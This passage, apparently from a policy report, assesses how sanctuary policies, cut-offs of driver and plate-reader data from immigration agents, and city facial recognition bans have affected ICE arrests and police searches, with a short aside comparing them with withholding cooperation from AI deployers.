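The largest limit is the period studied. In November 2014 the federal government replaced Secure Communities with a program that focused on people convicted of serious crimes, so ICE was not trying very hard to get back the people whom the sanctuary counties released. It has been trying very hard since January 2025.

### The surge of 2025

Hausman now works on the Deportation Data Project, which obtains ICE's arrest records through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. Nearly every recent analysis relies on those records, so an error in the records would affect all of those analyses. Blair and Hausman (2026), in *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration*, compared January 2026 with the second half of 2024. ICE arrests that led to detention had risen by a factor of 4.4. Transfers from jails and prisons had roughly doubled,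 while street arrests, which include arrests at immigration courts and at routine ICE check-ins, had risen elevenfold.

Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein (2025), in *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments*, broke down ICE arrests by state. They work for the Prison Policy Initiative, a think tank that campaigns against incarceration and urges states to refuse to cooperate with ICE. They split 2025 at May 20, when a White House official demanded that ICE triple its arrests to 3,000 a day, and scaled the arrest counts for both periods to four months. The table gives arrests per 100,000 residents before and after that date. The Texas figures are calculated from their arrest counts and the state's population.

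| State | Jails and lock-ups | Everywhere else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1.7 → 3.7 | 5.9 → 17.3 | 7.6 → 21.0 |
| New York | 1.3 → 2.8 | 8.2 → 23.6 | 9.5 → 26.4 |
| Massachusetts | 1.8 → 3.4 | 25.2 → 39.4 | 27.0 → 42.8 |
| New Jersey | 13.2 → 20.0 | 7.7 → 20.3 | 20.9 → 40.4 |
| Florida | 23.9 → 39.1 | 15.4 → 19.1 | 39.3 → 58.2 |
| Texas | 43 → 64 | 15 → 46 | 58 → 110 |

Illinois has the strictest policy of these states. Its police may not transfer anyone to immigration agents or let agents talk to a prisoner, even by telephone, with narrow exceptions such as a criminal arrest warrant. They must also report how they answered every request from immigration agents, and the state publishes the results. Florida and Texas require local agencies to help ICE. The most convincing evidence in the table is the more than tenfold gap in jail arrests between these two approaches.

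Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein conclude that arrest rates jumped much less in the states that resisted. That is right in absolute terms, since the rate rose by 13 arrests per 100,000 people in Illinois and by 52 in Texas. But the rate nearly tripled in Illinois, while it not quite doubled in Texas. Illinois's refusal to cooperate kept arrests low compared with Texas, but it didn't stop them from rising quickly once ICE decided to make more.

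New Jersey's policy only partly limits cooperation with ICE. Since 2019 the state has barred its police from 287(g) agreements, under which ICE deputizes local officers to enforce immigration law, but some sheriffs still let agents into their jails. The sheriff of Morris County said in 2017, before the ban, that agents came every other day, and saw no need for a formal agreement. In late 2025 New Jersey's rate of jail arrests was more than five times that of Illinois, although both states had rules against cooperation. On the outcome scale, New Jersey had changed the terms and Illinois had come close to ending one use.

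### How much the raw comparisons can bear

None of these figures comes from a design like Hausman's. The strict states mostly adopted their policies before the surge, so there is no adoption during it to study, and they differ from Texas in many other ways. *State Variations in ICE Arrests* (Ong, Ong and Pech, 2025) found that a state's arrest rate was related to its share of Trump voters, the share of noncitizens in its population, and the share of Latinos among those noncitizens. States that voted for Trump also tend to cooperate with ICE, so a raw comparison mixes the effect of the policy with the effects of whatever else those states have in common.

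State arrest rates also depend on the denominator. ICE made 234 arrests in West Virginia from late May to mid-October 2025, or about 13 per 100,000 residents, well below the rate in Illinois. But only 17,100 noncitizens lived in West Virginia in 2024. In August 2026, Stateline's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE* divided arrests by the number of noncitizens instead, and West Virginia had one of the highest rates in the country.

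The jail finding holds with either denominator. Stateline, a news service that covers state government, used data from January 20, 2025 to March 10, 2026. It found the lowest rates of jail arrest in Oregon, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, all of which have strict sanctuary policies. The highest rates were in Wyoming, West Virginia, Mississippi, Alabama and New Mexico. Unlike the other four, New Mexico has laws that limit cooperation. In July 2026 its ethics commission sued the state corrections department for allegedly breaking one of them, so the state's written policy may be a poor guide to what its officials do.

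Arrests can also be compared with the number of unauthorized immigrants in each state. ICE made more than 94,000 arrests in Texas over the same period, almost three times as many as in California, which has more unauthorized immigrants, according to the Washington Examiner's *State by state*. This is consistent with policy having a large effect, but the comparison can't separate policy from other differences between the states.

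In July 2026, The New York Times' *Trump blasts ‘sanctuary’ states, but many still aid deportations* reviewed 18 states that the administration had attacked for their sanctuary policies. In 17 of them, ICE was taking more people each month from state and local custody than in Biden's last year, and in 12 the number had more than doubled. These increases do not necessarily contradict the findings above, because sanctuary policies deliberately allow some transfers. California's prison system, for example, has coordinated the transfer of nearly 13,000 people convicted of serious felonies since 2019. Blair and Hausman also note that under Biden, ICE often declined to collect people who did not meet its priorities. Part of the rise is therefore probably people whom these states were always willing to hand over but ICE previously chose not to take.

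### Whether the arrests moved to the streets

Sanctuary policies could displace arrests if agents who cannot collect someone at the jail arrest that person, or somebody else, outside it. Arthur (2025), in *WaPo Delivers a Nothingburger on ICE ‘At-Large’ Arrests*, argues that this explains the rise in street arrests, because jails that refuse detainers force officers to look for people elsewhere. Arthur writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors tighter immigration limits. The Department of Homeland Security gives much the same explanation.

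Jails' refusal to cooperate with ICE does not seem to be the main cause of the rise in street arrests, because those arrests rose nearly everywhere. In Texas, where ICE has full access to jails, arrests outside jails tripled after May 2025. Stateline found that seven of the ten states with the highest rates of street arrest per noncitizen cooperate with ICE. Border czar Tom Homan had promised to "flood the zone" in sanctuary cities and spare states like Florida, but Florida's rate was about the same as Washington's and higher than Connecticut's. According to University of Colorado Boulder (2026), arrests in 2025 grew by nearly the same amount in the ICE regions run from Boston (224 percent) and Atlanta (228 percent).

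Street arrests did not make up for the missing jail arrests in Illinois. Florida's jail rate was 35 points higher in late 2025, and Illinois also had slightly fewer arrests outside jails. Massachusetts is the best case for displacement from jail to street arrests. It has few jail arrests and many street arrests, and its total per resident was higher than Alabama's. Some targeted displacement also happened. Maine, Minnesota and the District of Columbia were among the ten places with the highest street arrest rates, after the administration singled out such places for their policies.

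Minnesota also shows the drawbacks of the substitute. *ICE arrests in Minnesota return to pre-surge levels while soaring nationwide* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 federal agents arrested 2,441 immigrants there in January 2026, less than one arrest per agent that month. Agents killed two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, and the administration wound down the operation after the outcry. From March to July, Minnesota had fewer than 250 arrests each month.

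But street arrests, the substitute for jail transfers, have become easier to make. Washington State, which severely limits those transfers, had about 24 immigration arrests in June and July 2024 combined. *New records detail ICE arrests in Washington during summer surge* (Sagrero Álvarez, 2026) reports about 700 a month in the same months of 2026, nearly all on the street. Agents make many of these arrests in traffic stops, using state driver and plate records. David Morales, who leads an immigrant response network in Yakima, complained in the article of "many victories that turn out to not be victories". Even so, 700 a month is about 9 arrests per 100,000 residents, compared with about 15 nationally in July 2026.

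Street arrests also affect different people. Stateline found that 81 percent of street arrests in the District of Columbia were for immigration offenses only, and that the share was about two thirds or more in 14 states with sanctuary policies. Refusing a detainer may protect the person in jail while an agent arrests a neighbor with no criminal record. Hausman's study of deportations after local arrests would not have detected this.

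Displacement of arrests between states may matter more than displacement from jails to streets. NPR's *Immigration arrests soar, hitting 50,000 in July* (2026) reports that ICE made nearly 50,000 arrests in July 2026, more than half of them in Texas, Florida, California and Georgia. *Inside the 'Shadow Surge' Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* (Villagran, 2026) attributes much of the rise to police forces that cooperate with ICE. *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), written for the advocacy group FWD.us, estimates that ICE has deputized more than 29,000 state and local officers, compared with its own 11,600 deportation officers. A state that refuses to help can probably lower arrests within its borders, but it can't stop ICE from getting help from police in other states, and the national total has reached a record.

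### Lawsuits, money and threats

The federal government has tried to deter refusal, but has mostly lost in court. Judges have ruled that detainers are voluntary requests. The New York Times reported that in June 2026 judges dismissed, for now, federal suits against a Los Angeles ordinance and the policies of several New Jersey cities. Illinois and Rochester, New York, had won similar rulings the year before, and New York City won one in October 2026. Courts in California and Washington State have blocked the administration from withholding some or all federal funding over these policies, but those injunctions are under appeal.

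The government's best remaining argument relies on two federal statutes, sections 1373 and 1644, which forbid states and cities to stop their officials from sharing immigration information with federal agencies. Vaughan (2026) told the Senate that these laws don't commandeer anyone because they only preserve officials' discretion to share. That position has been harder to defend since the Supreme Court's sports betting decision, which treated federal prohibitions on state action the same way as federal commands to act.

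Threats can work without a court victory. After the Minneapolis killings, Homan offered to move agents elsewhere if governments gave ICE access to their jails or deputized their police. Prison Policy Initiative's *Cooperation with ICE doesn’t stop community arrests* (2026) calls this a false bargain, because ICE kept making mass arrests in communities whether or not their states cooperated. Some states softened their policies anyway. New Jersey's legislature dropped proposed limits on jail arrests in March 2026, after the administration publicized the case of a man charged with sex crimes against a child. Other threats had come to nothing by that summer, including Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's idea of pulling customs officers from airports in liberal cities.

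Congress has also used money, which it has more freedom to do. An immigration package that Trump signed in June 2026 includes $31 billion for ICE activities, such as support for police with 287(g) agreements, and another $350 million to expand enforcement in places that refuse such agreements. Under this arrangement, states that refuse keep their grants but face more agents, and the money lowers ICE's cost of making the street arrests that replace jail arrests.

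### From jail cells to AI systems

Refusing detainers worked in Hausman's period because ICE depended on jails for most of its arrests inside the country and had no cheap substitute. A body that wants to withhold cooperation from an AI deployer should look for the same two conditions. Whether a deployer can afford a substitute may change over time. Street arrests were too expensive to replace jail arrests in 2014, but a much larger budget had made them routine by 2026. A deployer with plenty of money may be able to withstand a refusal that would have stopped it a few years earlier.

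Two other features of jails are less common with AI. First, a prisoner is in one place, so only the county holding that person can hand them over that day, whereas records can have many copies. Second, ICE had to ask for each person, and a jail that gets a written request knows there is something it can refuse. An agent who searches a shared database may not need anyone's permission at the time, and the officials who own the data may not know about the search. Supplier contracts also differ from jails, since a police software company can usually replace a city it loses with another customer, while ICE could not get the person it wanted from another jail.

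## Access logs: whether withheld data stayed withheld

Officials may not notice when an agent searches a shared database, but most of these systems log every search, and outsiders can request the logs under public records laws. Researchers can then check who searched a state's or city's data after the date it claimed to have closed it.

Log entries usually give the time, the searching agency, and the plate or name searched, but much less about the purpose. Flock Safety, the largest supplier of license plate readers, requires officers to enter a reason, but "investigation" is enough. Queries through Nlets, the police data exchange, include no reason. Flock's logs also omit what a search found, so researchers need arrest records to tie a search to an arrest. Each log covers only one system, so if an agent buys an address from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records,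 the purchase doesn't appear in the state's log. Researchers can therefore use logs to prove that a cut-off failed, but not that it held.

### How Flock's customers share plate records

Flock, a Georgia company founded in 2017, has more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights. Each customer's cameras form a separate network. The customer can keep the network to itself, let selected agencies search it, or open it to all police agencies within a certain distance, in its state, or in the whole country. Customers turn on the nationwide option, called National Lookup, by ticking one box in the settings.

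Flock gives each customer two monthly logs. The Organization Audit lists searches by the customer's own officers, and the Network Audit lists searches outsiders ran on the customer's cameras. A separate Network Sharing report lists the agencies the customer picked one by one. A police chief who reads only the sharing report could miss everyone who got in through National Lookup.

In June 2025, Flock's chief executive urged customers to use the audits to check who was searching their cameras, but many had not done so. When the researchers asked for the logs, Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that logs nobody at the agency had reviewed were not public records. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports. Records officers elsewhere did not seem to know how to find them.

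### What the Washington audits revealed

The researchers asked 48 Washington law enforcement agencies for their records in July 2025. Their findings draw on 31 agencies, including 22 for which they obtained Network Audits. The Border Patrol had searched the cameras of 17 of those 22.

Eight agencies shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025: the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. Another ten police departments, including Renton's and Mukilteo's, had not explicitly authorized the Border Patrol, but their audits list its searches from at least May 9 to August 24, 2025. Dozens of federal users ran thousands of searches. Some gave the reason as "immigration", others as "USBP" or "targeting".

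Local officers also ran searches on behalf of federal agents. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. The researchers concluded that this almost certainly broke the Keep Washington Working Act, the 2019 law that bars state and local agencies from using their staff, money or equipment to help enforce civil immigration law. Officers in other states ran thousands of searches of Washington cameras for reasons such as "ICE" or "criminal alien", often from places where helping ICE is legal. Washington can't punish those officers, who had access because Washington police shared the cameras with them.

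The researchers could find these searches only because the officers had typed an honest reason. The count is a minimum, and it would drop if officers learned to type a different reason, even if they searched just as often.

How the Border Patrol got into the ten unauthorized networks is still unclear. Flock had been running a pilot program with U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, but disclosed it only in August 2025, after journalists in Colorado found CBP searching cameras there. That program may have given the Border Patrol access to the whole national system. Or the departments may have ticked the National Lookup box without realizing that it gave federal agents access. The records do not show who ticked it.

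The study credits limiting sharing to in-state agencies with protecting Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County, the three jurisdictions with no recorded Border Patrol or immigration searches. But its table marks Kittitas County as sharing with agencies outside Washington and with federal postal inspectors, and covers only one month of that county's audits. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state agencies in their sharing reports, yet the Border Patrol searched data from both. In-state sharing may well help, but the evidence for it is limited to Olympia and Mount Vernon.

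Flock Safety replied a day later in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025). The company complained that the researchers had never contacted it. It said that every customer has "complete control" over sharing and that it never shares customer data without the customer's knowledge or permission. It also said that it had removed federal agencies from its state and national lookups months earlier, and that it had introduced filters that block searches whose stated reason mentions immigration where state law forbids such searches.

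If the departments ticked the box themselves, Flock's claim that customers are in control could be literally true. The departments would still have been wrong about who could search their cameras, and KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, reported that the findings surprised some of them. Flock had admitted in August that it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" about federal access. The filters block a search only if the officer types a forbidden word. Removing federal agencies from the lookups is a more serious fix, but most of the audits end in July or August 2025, too early to test it.

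Some Washington departments shut off nationwide access after the study, and several cities elsewhere had already canceled or suspended their Flock contracts that year. The Washington departments' change is step three on the scale, changed settings or terms.

### How Nlets answers a query

Agents usually get the registration record behind a plate through Nlets, a network that the UW Center for Human Rights describes in *Roadside Assist* (2026). An agent enters the plate number and the querying agency's ORI, a nine-character identifier that the FBI issues. Nlets holds no records itself, so it checks the ORI and passes the query to the state that registered the car. In Washington, the query goes through a State Patrol system called ACCESS to the Department of Licensing's records, and the owner's name and address come back in about two seconds. A state can set its system to refuse queries from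 particular ORIs.

Federal officers have testified in Portland, Oregon, that they drive to places they consider "target rich", run the plates of cars there, and check the owners' names against Homeland Security databases. If a check suggests that the owner is in the country illegally, they usually make the arrest at once, without a warrant.

Nlets reported to Congress that ICE and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) make roughly 900,000 queries a year nationwide, a figure that excludes CBP. Washington State alone counted 2,671,776 queries of its driver and vehicle records by federal agencies through Nlets between January 1 and November 30, 2025. Many of those were lawful checks at the Canadian border, but nobody can separate them from the rest by purpose because the queries don't include one.

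Laws against sharing driver data for immigration enforcement can fail to restrict a system like this, for three reasons given in the letters that 40 members of Congress sent to governors on November 12, 2025 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025). The laws often bind only the motor vehicle department, while the state police run the connection to Nlets. They restrict what state employees do, but no employee handles the queries. And they often apply only when the state knows that a request concerns immigration, which is never clear from the query.

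### Washington's successive cut-offs

Washington has tried repeatedly to close these records to immigration agents.

| When | What Washington closed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | E-mailed requests without a judicial warrant; four federal offices' accounts on the licensing department's own database | Other federal accounts; Nlets |
| August 27, 2025 | The database accounts of HSI and ICE's deportation branch | Nlets |
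| November 19, 2025 | Nlets, for ICE's deportation branch | Nlets, for HSI and CBP |
| January 2026 | Nlets, for HSI | Nlets, for CBP |
| By July 2026 | Driver photos, for CBP; some of CBP's queries | Nlets, under other agency codes |

Journalists or researchers prompted most of these steps. The Seattle Times found in 2018 that licensing staff were e-mailing driver records to immigration agents. In July 2025 the television station King 5 found that ICE was searching the department's database. Officials denied it, then reversed themselves the next day and accused ICE of lying about why it was searching.

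The block of November 2025 is the best evidence that the lawmakers' request had an effect. Governor Bob Ferguson's office acted after members of Congress contacted it, and the lawmakers' letter listed Washington among the states that had already blocked ICE. But ICE still obtained data after the letter. The UW Center for Human Rights (2026) published the record of a query made under an ICE code, CAICE08T0, on November 16, four days after the letter. The licensing department's system returned the vehicle owner's details within the same second. ICE agents had spotted the owner, a Washington resident working in Oregon, leaving a Latino grocery store. They arrested him, and the block took effect three days later.

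It also did not cover HSI, which is part of ICE. The State Patrol confirmed to the researchers in December that HSI could still query Nlets. The state presumably left HSI connected because it traditionally investigates crimes such as drug trafficking, but the Trump administration has reportedly moved most of its investigators to deportation work.

In *Immigration agents still access WA licensing data, UW report shows*, Shapiro reported that state officials objected to the suggestion that they were actively helping immigration enforcement, since they can't see why an agent runs a query. They also argued that CBP has legitimate uses for the data, such as checking whether an adult traveling with a young child is wanted for trafficking. A wider block would make such checks harder, but that does not explain why CBP should be able to run the plate of a van outside a hardware store.

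### Queries under other codes

The governor's office counted more than 108,000 blocked searches between November 19, 2025 and July 14, 2026, as Guzman (2026) reported in *UW report says Washington driver data was used in 58 immigration arrests*. ICE made 28,589 of them, HSI 30,290 and CBP 49,291.

That works out to about 450 blocked searches a day. Federal agencies had been running about 8,000 a day on Washington's records in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the State Patrol and the licensing department have given researchers very different totals. Most of the searches that weren't blocked may have been border checks and criminal investigations. The blocked total also includes some searches that succeeded on a later try. According to Through the Static's *UWCHR examines DMV-to-DHS pipeline in four states and highlights four loopholes* (2026), an activist news site's account of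 the University of Washington researchers' latest report, a blocked agent often gets a message that the state prohibits such use, then switches to another agency code and searches again.

In several cases, a query under a CBP code came shortly before an arrest by an ICE team. Either ICE agents were logging in under CBP's codes or CBP was running searches for them. This kind of displacement is very easy because the agents need no new supplier, warrant or budget. Washington has reached "changed settings" on the outcome scale, but the same use continues under other codes.

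By November 11, 2026, the UW Center for Human Rights (2026) had verified 406 immigration arrests that followed a federal search of Washington's records through Nlets, going back to August 2025. The searches came from 44 agency codes. To verify a case, the researchers match the search of a particular plate with a known arrest. The running totals show how quickly the count has grown:

| Date of count | Verified arrests |
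|---|---|
| January 8, 2026 | 9 |
| July 27, 2026 | 64 |
| August 6, 2026 | 90 |
| September 2, 2026 | 213 |
| October 13, 2026 | 356 |
| November 11, 2026 | 406 |

The total in this table more than doubled in the four weeks to September 2, but the table doesn't distinguish an increase in arrests from an increase in the number researchers have found. The total includes arrests from as far back as August 2025, some of them before the blocks, and researchers who request more logs and hear from more families will find more cases even if agents change nothing. Arrests were also rising. Reynolds (2026), in *State data is being used by federal officials*, found that ICE made more than twice as many arrests in Washington in June and July 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

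The tally is also a minimum. *How ICE Continues to Wield Washington's Own Data* (Sundberg, 2026) quotes the center's director, Angelina Godoy, calling the 356 cases then known "likely only a small fraction" of the total. Some arrests might have happened without the search that preceded them, because agents who lost the registration record might have followed the van anyway. The 406 cases do show that agents still got state data after the cut-offs. Nobody has published the kind of sample needed to measure how much the cut-offs reduced that access, such as a random sample of roadside arrests from before and after each block, with the share that followed a state query.

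### What the states did after the letter

The lawmakers asked 19 governors to block ICE, HSI and the Border Patrol, and to consider blocking other federal agencies that now work on immigration. The 19 included the governors of Arizona, California, Colorado, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey. In early November 2025, Nlets knew of only four states that had blocked ICE: Illinois, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota. Washington followed that month, and Oregon was working on a block.

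Documented responses come from only a few states. Cecil TV reported that a Colorado state senator who chairs the judiciary committee was willing to advance bills to stop the sharing.

Maryland went furthest. It already had a privacy law against sharing such records for immigration enforcement, and by spring 2026 one chamber of its legislature had passed a bill to close the Nlets route, according to ArcaMax. A new law then limited ICE's access to Motor Vehicle Administration data. In November, Zawodny (2026) reported in *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE* that agents were still using immigrants' records to make traffic stops and arrests.

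The Washington Examiner's *California to hand over driver's license data after DHS threats* (2026) reported in April that the state expected to give its driver records to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose system lets states check whether someone holds two licenses. Piedmont Exedra's *As California debated sharing data on drivers* described how federal agencies subpoenaed the association that summer for 17 million commercial drivers' records. Twenty-two state attorneys general sued, and a federal judge blocked the demand in August, according to WMAL's *Judge Blocks DHS Demand for States’ Driver Records* (2026). Even if California had cut off all access to its records through Nlets, they could still have become available through an association that the state doesn't control.

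The Department of Homeland Security is also trying to expand its access through Nlets. In October 2025 it announced that it wanted to link Nlets to SAVE, its program for checking immigration and citizenship status (Route Fifty, 2025). Nlets does not let agents download records in bulk, so a block still forces them to look up plates one at a time. A link to SAVE could change that, depending on its design.

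The letter had a modest effect. It probably sped up Washington's first block and gave legislators in other states something to act on, which is a fair result for a request that carried no penalty. Agents can still see most of what they could see before the letter.

### License photos and face searches

Driver records matter for AI because they contain clear, front-facing photos with verified names attached, which are close to ideal for a facial recognition database. In 2025, 41 states shared license photos through Nlets. According to *Roadside Assist*, a 2019 ICE statement in the records of a New York court case describes using motor vehicle photos "while conducting facial recognition searches".

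ICE agents now carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with more than 200 million photos. The lawmakers' letter cited reports that the app can access data from Nlets, but said it "remains unclear" whether ICE uses license photos for facial recognition. The app may use Nlets only to look up a person's record after identifying the face from another source, such as a border photo. An Nlets log could show that a federal agency retrieved a photo, but not whether anyone later ran facial recognition on it. Checking that would require the app's own logs, which belong to the federal government.

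A state can still reduce the data that federal agents receive. Because Washington withholds photos from CBP, agents get a name and address but no picture, at least under the codes that the state has identified. Withholding photos doesn't affect the copies that federal agencies already hold. Data strikers face the same problem when a company keeps a model it has already trained.

### Buying what states withhold

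Agents who can't get a record from a state may be able to buy it. *American Dragnet*, a report from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, describes how ICE came to rely on private data brokers as well as government records. ICE's sources include utility customer records, call records, employment records and credit headers, the part of a credit file with a person's name and addresses. A family that has never had a driver's license probably still has an electricity bill with its address on it.

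The report dates this shift to the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, well before most states closed their driver records to ICE. ICE was already buying data by then, so the closures did not cause it to start.

Some states also sell the records they refuse to share. *Through the Static* reports that in 2025 Washington's licensing agency had contracts with 14 companies, including the credit bureau Experian, which also has a direct contract with ICE. Washington's contracts strictly limit the use of its data for immigration enforcement, and the limits also cover anyone the broker passes the data to. Experian's two contracts do not prove that Washington's records reached ICE. Enforcing the limits depends on the broker checking its customers and the state checking the broker, whereas the State Patrol can refuse an agency code in its own system.

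Enforcement of privacy law against brokers is just as uncertain. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, August 2026) reported allegations that brokers were selling data to police and immigration agencies in violation of Maryland's privacy law, one of the strictest in the country.

Brokers can also help agencies get around a state's settings in Nlets. Twenty states and the District of Columbia let outside agencies search license records by name and date of birth. The others require a license number, which in theory prevents an agent from looking up anyone at will, but the lawmakers noted that brokers sell license numbers too.

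### What makes a cut-off hold

Washington's system answers every query except those from codes on a blocklist. An agent can switch codes in seconds, but the state has to discover each new code, usually after an arrest. Refusing all federal queries about drivers except those from approved offices would shift the burden to the agencies. The lawmakers proposed a similar approach, in which state employees would review requests from blocked agencies before releasing data. Researchers have also suggested a setting that would answer federal queries only with data from enhanced driver's licenses, which only U.S. citizens can hold. Flock's customers have a simpler choice. A department that leaves National Lookup off and picks its partners one by one at least knows which agencies it intended to give access.

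A default covers only the system it belongs to, and driver records leave a state through several. OPB's *New UW report shows how feds gather Washington driver data* (2026) lists four: the motor vehicle department's own database, Nlets, data brokers, and state or local agencies that pass records along. The researchers found gaps in all four states they studied, Maryland, Minnesota, New York and Washington. Before immigration agents arrested a high school theater manager in Kirkland, Washington, in 2025, someone at the Drug Enforcement Administration appears to have run one of the searches on him. To close that route, a state would have to block drug investigators as well, or require a judge's warrant for civil immigration requests, which Washington's governor is considering. An agent could still get around a warrant rule by lying about the purpose of the search.

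Somebody outside the agency also has to check. In Washington, the licensing department's denials were disproved only when reporters or researchers produced records, and six local agencies would not release camera logs that their own staff had never reviewed. Maryland requires its agencies to report every year on federal immigration requests for personal information, photos and face searches. The latest of these reports is the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration's *Federal Immigration Enforcement Requests for Data* (2026). But the agency that holds the data writes the report, and it can hardly count automated queries that state no purpose. Monthly totals of queries by agency code, along with the date of every block, would be more useful because outsiders could see when searches stopped under one code and started under another.

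New York has probably come closest to ending the use of its driver records for immigration enforcement. A CBP memo that DHS (2020) filed in court confirms that the state's Green Light Law cut CBP off from license, registration and plate records on Nlets in December 2019. The researchers found evidence that Maryland and Washington had shared records through Nlets in breach of state law, but found no such evidence for New York. In response to the block, DHS barred New Yorkers from enrolling in Global Entry and similar programs for faster border crossings. The state amended the law in April 2020 to let CBP see the records of people who apply for those programs, and DHS dropped the ban that summer. Despite New York's restrictions, ICE's arrests outside jails in the state nearly tripled during 2025, as they did in Illinois, which also blocks ICE from its driver records.

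## Case studies of city bans on facial recognition

New York State could block immigration agents from its driver records because it held them. A city that bans facial recognition usually has much less to withhold, because other organizations own most of the photo databases and software. Nearly all of these bans restrict the city's own staff.

### Who the bans bind

San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) bars city departments from obtaining, retaining, accessing or using facial recognition, or any information obtained from it. The sheriff and the district attorney can exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they need a particular system. The ban doesn't cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal noted at the time that it doesn't limit use by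 businesses or private individuals.

A few cities have restricted facial recognition beyond its use by their own staff. In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, also barred businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as restaurants. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, the first time it had lobbied there. Portland has authority over businesses inside the city, so this is ordinary jurisdiction rather than influence, but that authority is limited by federal power. The ban exempts anyone who needs the technology to comply with federal, state or local law, such as Customs and Border Protection at the airport. Baltimore passed a more unusual ordinance in 2021. According to Lazzarotti, Gavejian and Atrakchi (2021), in *Baltimore Officially Bans Private Use of Facial Recognition Technology*,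 it covered residents, businesses and most of the city government until December 2022, but not the police.

### How many bans there are

Most of the bans date from 2019 to 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in the next two years. By May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, put the total at 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont. The association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), updated that December, lists 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states, but it includes laws that allow the technology under conditions, so probably around 20 outright local bans are still in force. Local lawmakers are still writing surveillance rules, and in August 2026 Urbana, Illinois, began requiring council approval for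 new police technology and databases, according to WAND's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.

Some governments have repealed or loosened their bans. Virginia dropped its prohibition on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, and New Orleans loosened its ban the same month. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the trend to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. San Francisco still has its ban, but a ballot measure approved by voters in 2024 exempted police cameras and drones from the surveillance chapter of the San Francisco Administrative Code, which contains the ban. The local news site SFist interpreted the measure as permitting drones equipped with facial recognition.

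### Searches by other agencies

MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents for the Washington Post and found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly asked other agencies to run searches their own cities prohibited.

San Francisco police asked other agencies at least five times in 2020 and 2021 for help identifying suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. Two officers asked a fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies pool information, and one also asked the police in neighboring Daly City. No search returned a match. The department conceded that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences, and the department's spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

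Those are the searches that officers explicitly requested. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said that police commonly sent other agencies "be on the lookout" fliers with a suspect's picture, knowing that someone might run the face through facial recognition and reply. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". It happened at least once, in the 2020 gun case that EFF described, though the department maintains that its officers had already recognized the man. Secure Justice, a watchdog group, sued the city in 2024, arguing among other things that the breaches were more widespread than the police admitted. The Voice of San Francisco later reported that the case was ongoing.

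Austin's council banned facial recognition in June 2020, but the city's police got face searches from Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north that had a contract with Clearview AI. Clearview's software searches billions of photos scraped from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers e-mailed Leander at least six times to ask for searches, and Leander sent results in at least seven other cases where it wasn't clear that anyone had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches. He became known within the Austin department, and a detective there wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him.

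Some of these searches appear to have worked. One Austin officer replied to a set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much," and prosecutors later charged the man pictured with aggravated assault. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorized the searches and that it would review them.

The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup that the city's ban allowed officers to use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, saying that the law forbids the police to spend any resources on the technology, including staff time, and has "no carve-outs". The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities, including Northampton, where officials had said that police could still get such information.

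### Searches the bans prevented

Whether five requests in one city and 13 results in the other are few depends on how many searches these departments would have run without a ban. The New York Police Department, which is not under a ban, reported receiving 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019, or about 118 per 100,000 residents. At that rate, San Francisco and Austin would each have about a thousand requests a year.

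Comparing these cities with New York probably overstates the bans' effect. New York has its own facial recognition unit, while EFF notes that many smaller departments rely on state agencies, fusion centers and the FBI, and they probably search much less. The counts under the bans are also minimums, since requests made by phone leave no e-mail and investigators rarely mention facial recognition in police reports. Still, Austin's 13 results cover about 20 months, or about eight a year. If the documents captured only one search in ten, the total would be about 80 a year. My best guess is that the bans greatly reduced these departments' own use, but counts from the same city before and after its ban would be much better evidence than a comparison with New York.

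### New Orleans

New Orleans police broke the city's facial recognition ordinance with a private group's help. The council banned the technology in 2020, then voted 4–2 in July 2022 to let officers request searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). The revised law still barred using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". Officers could try to identify someone from a photo after a crime, but they could not scan people in the street.

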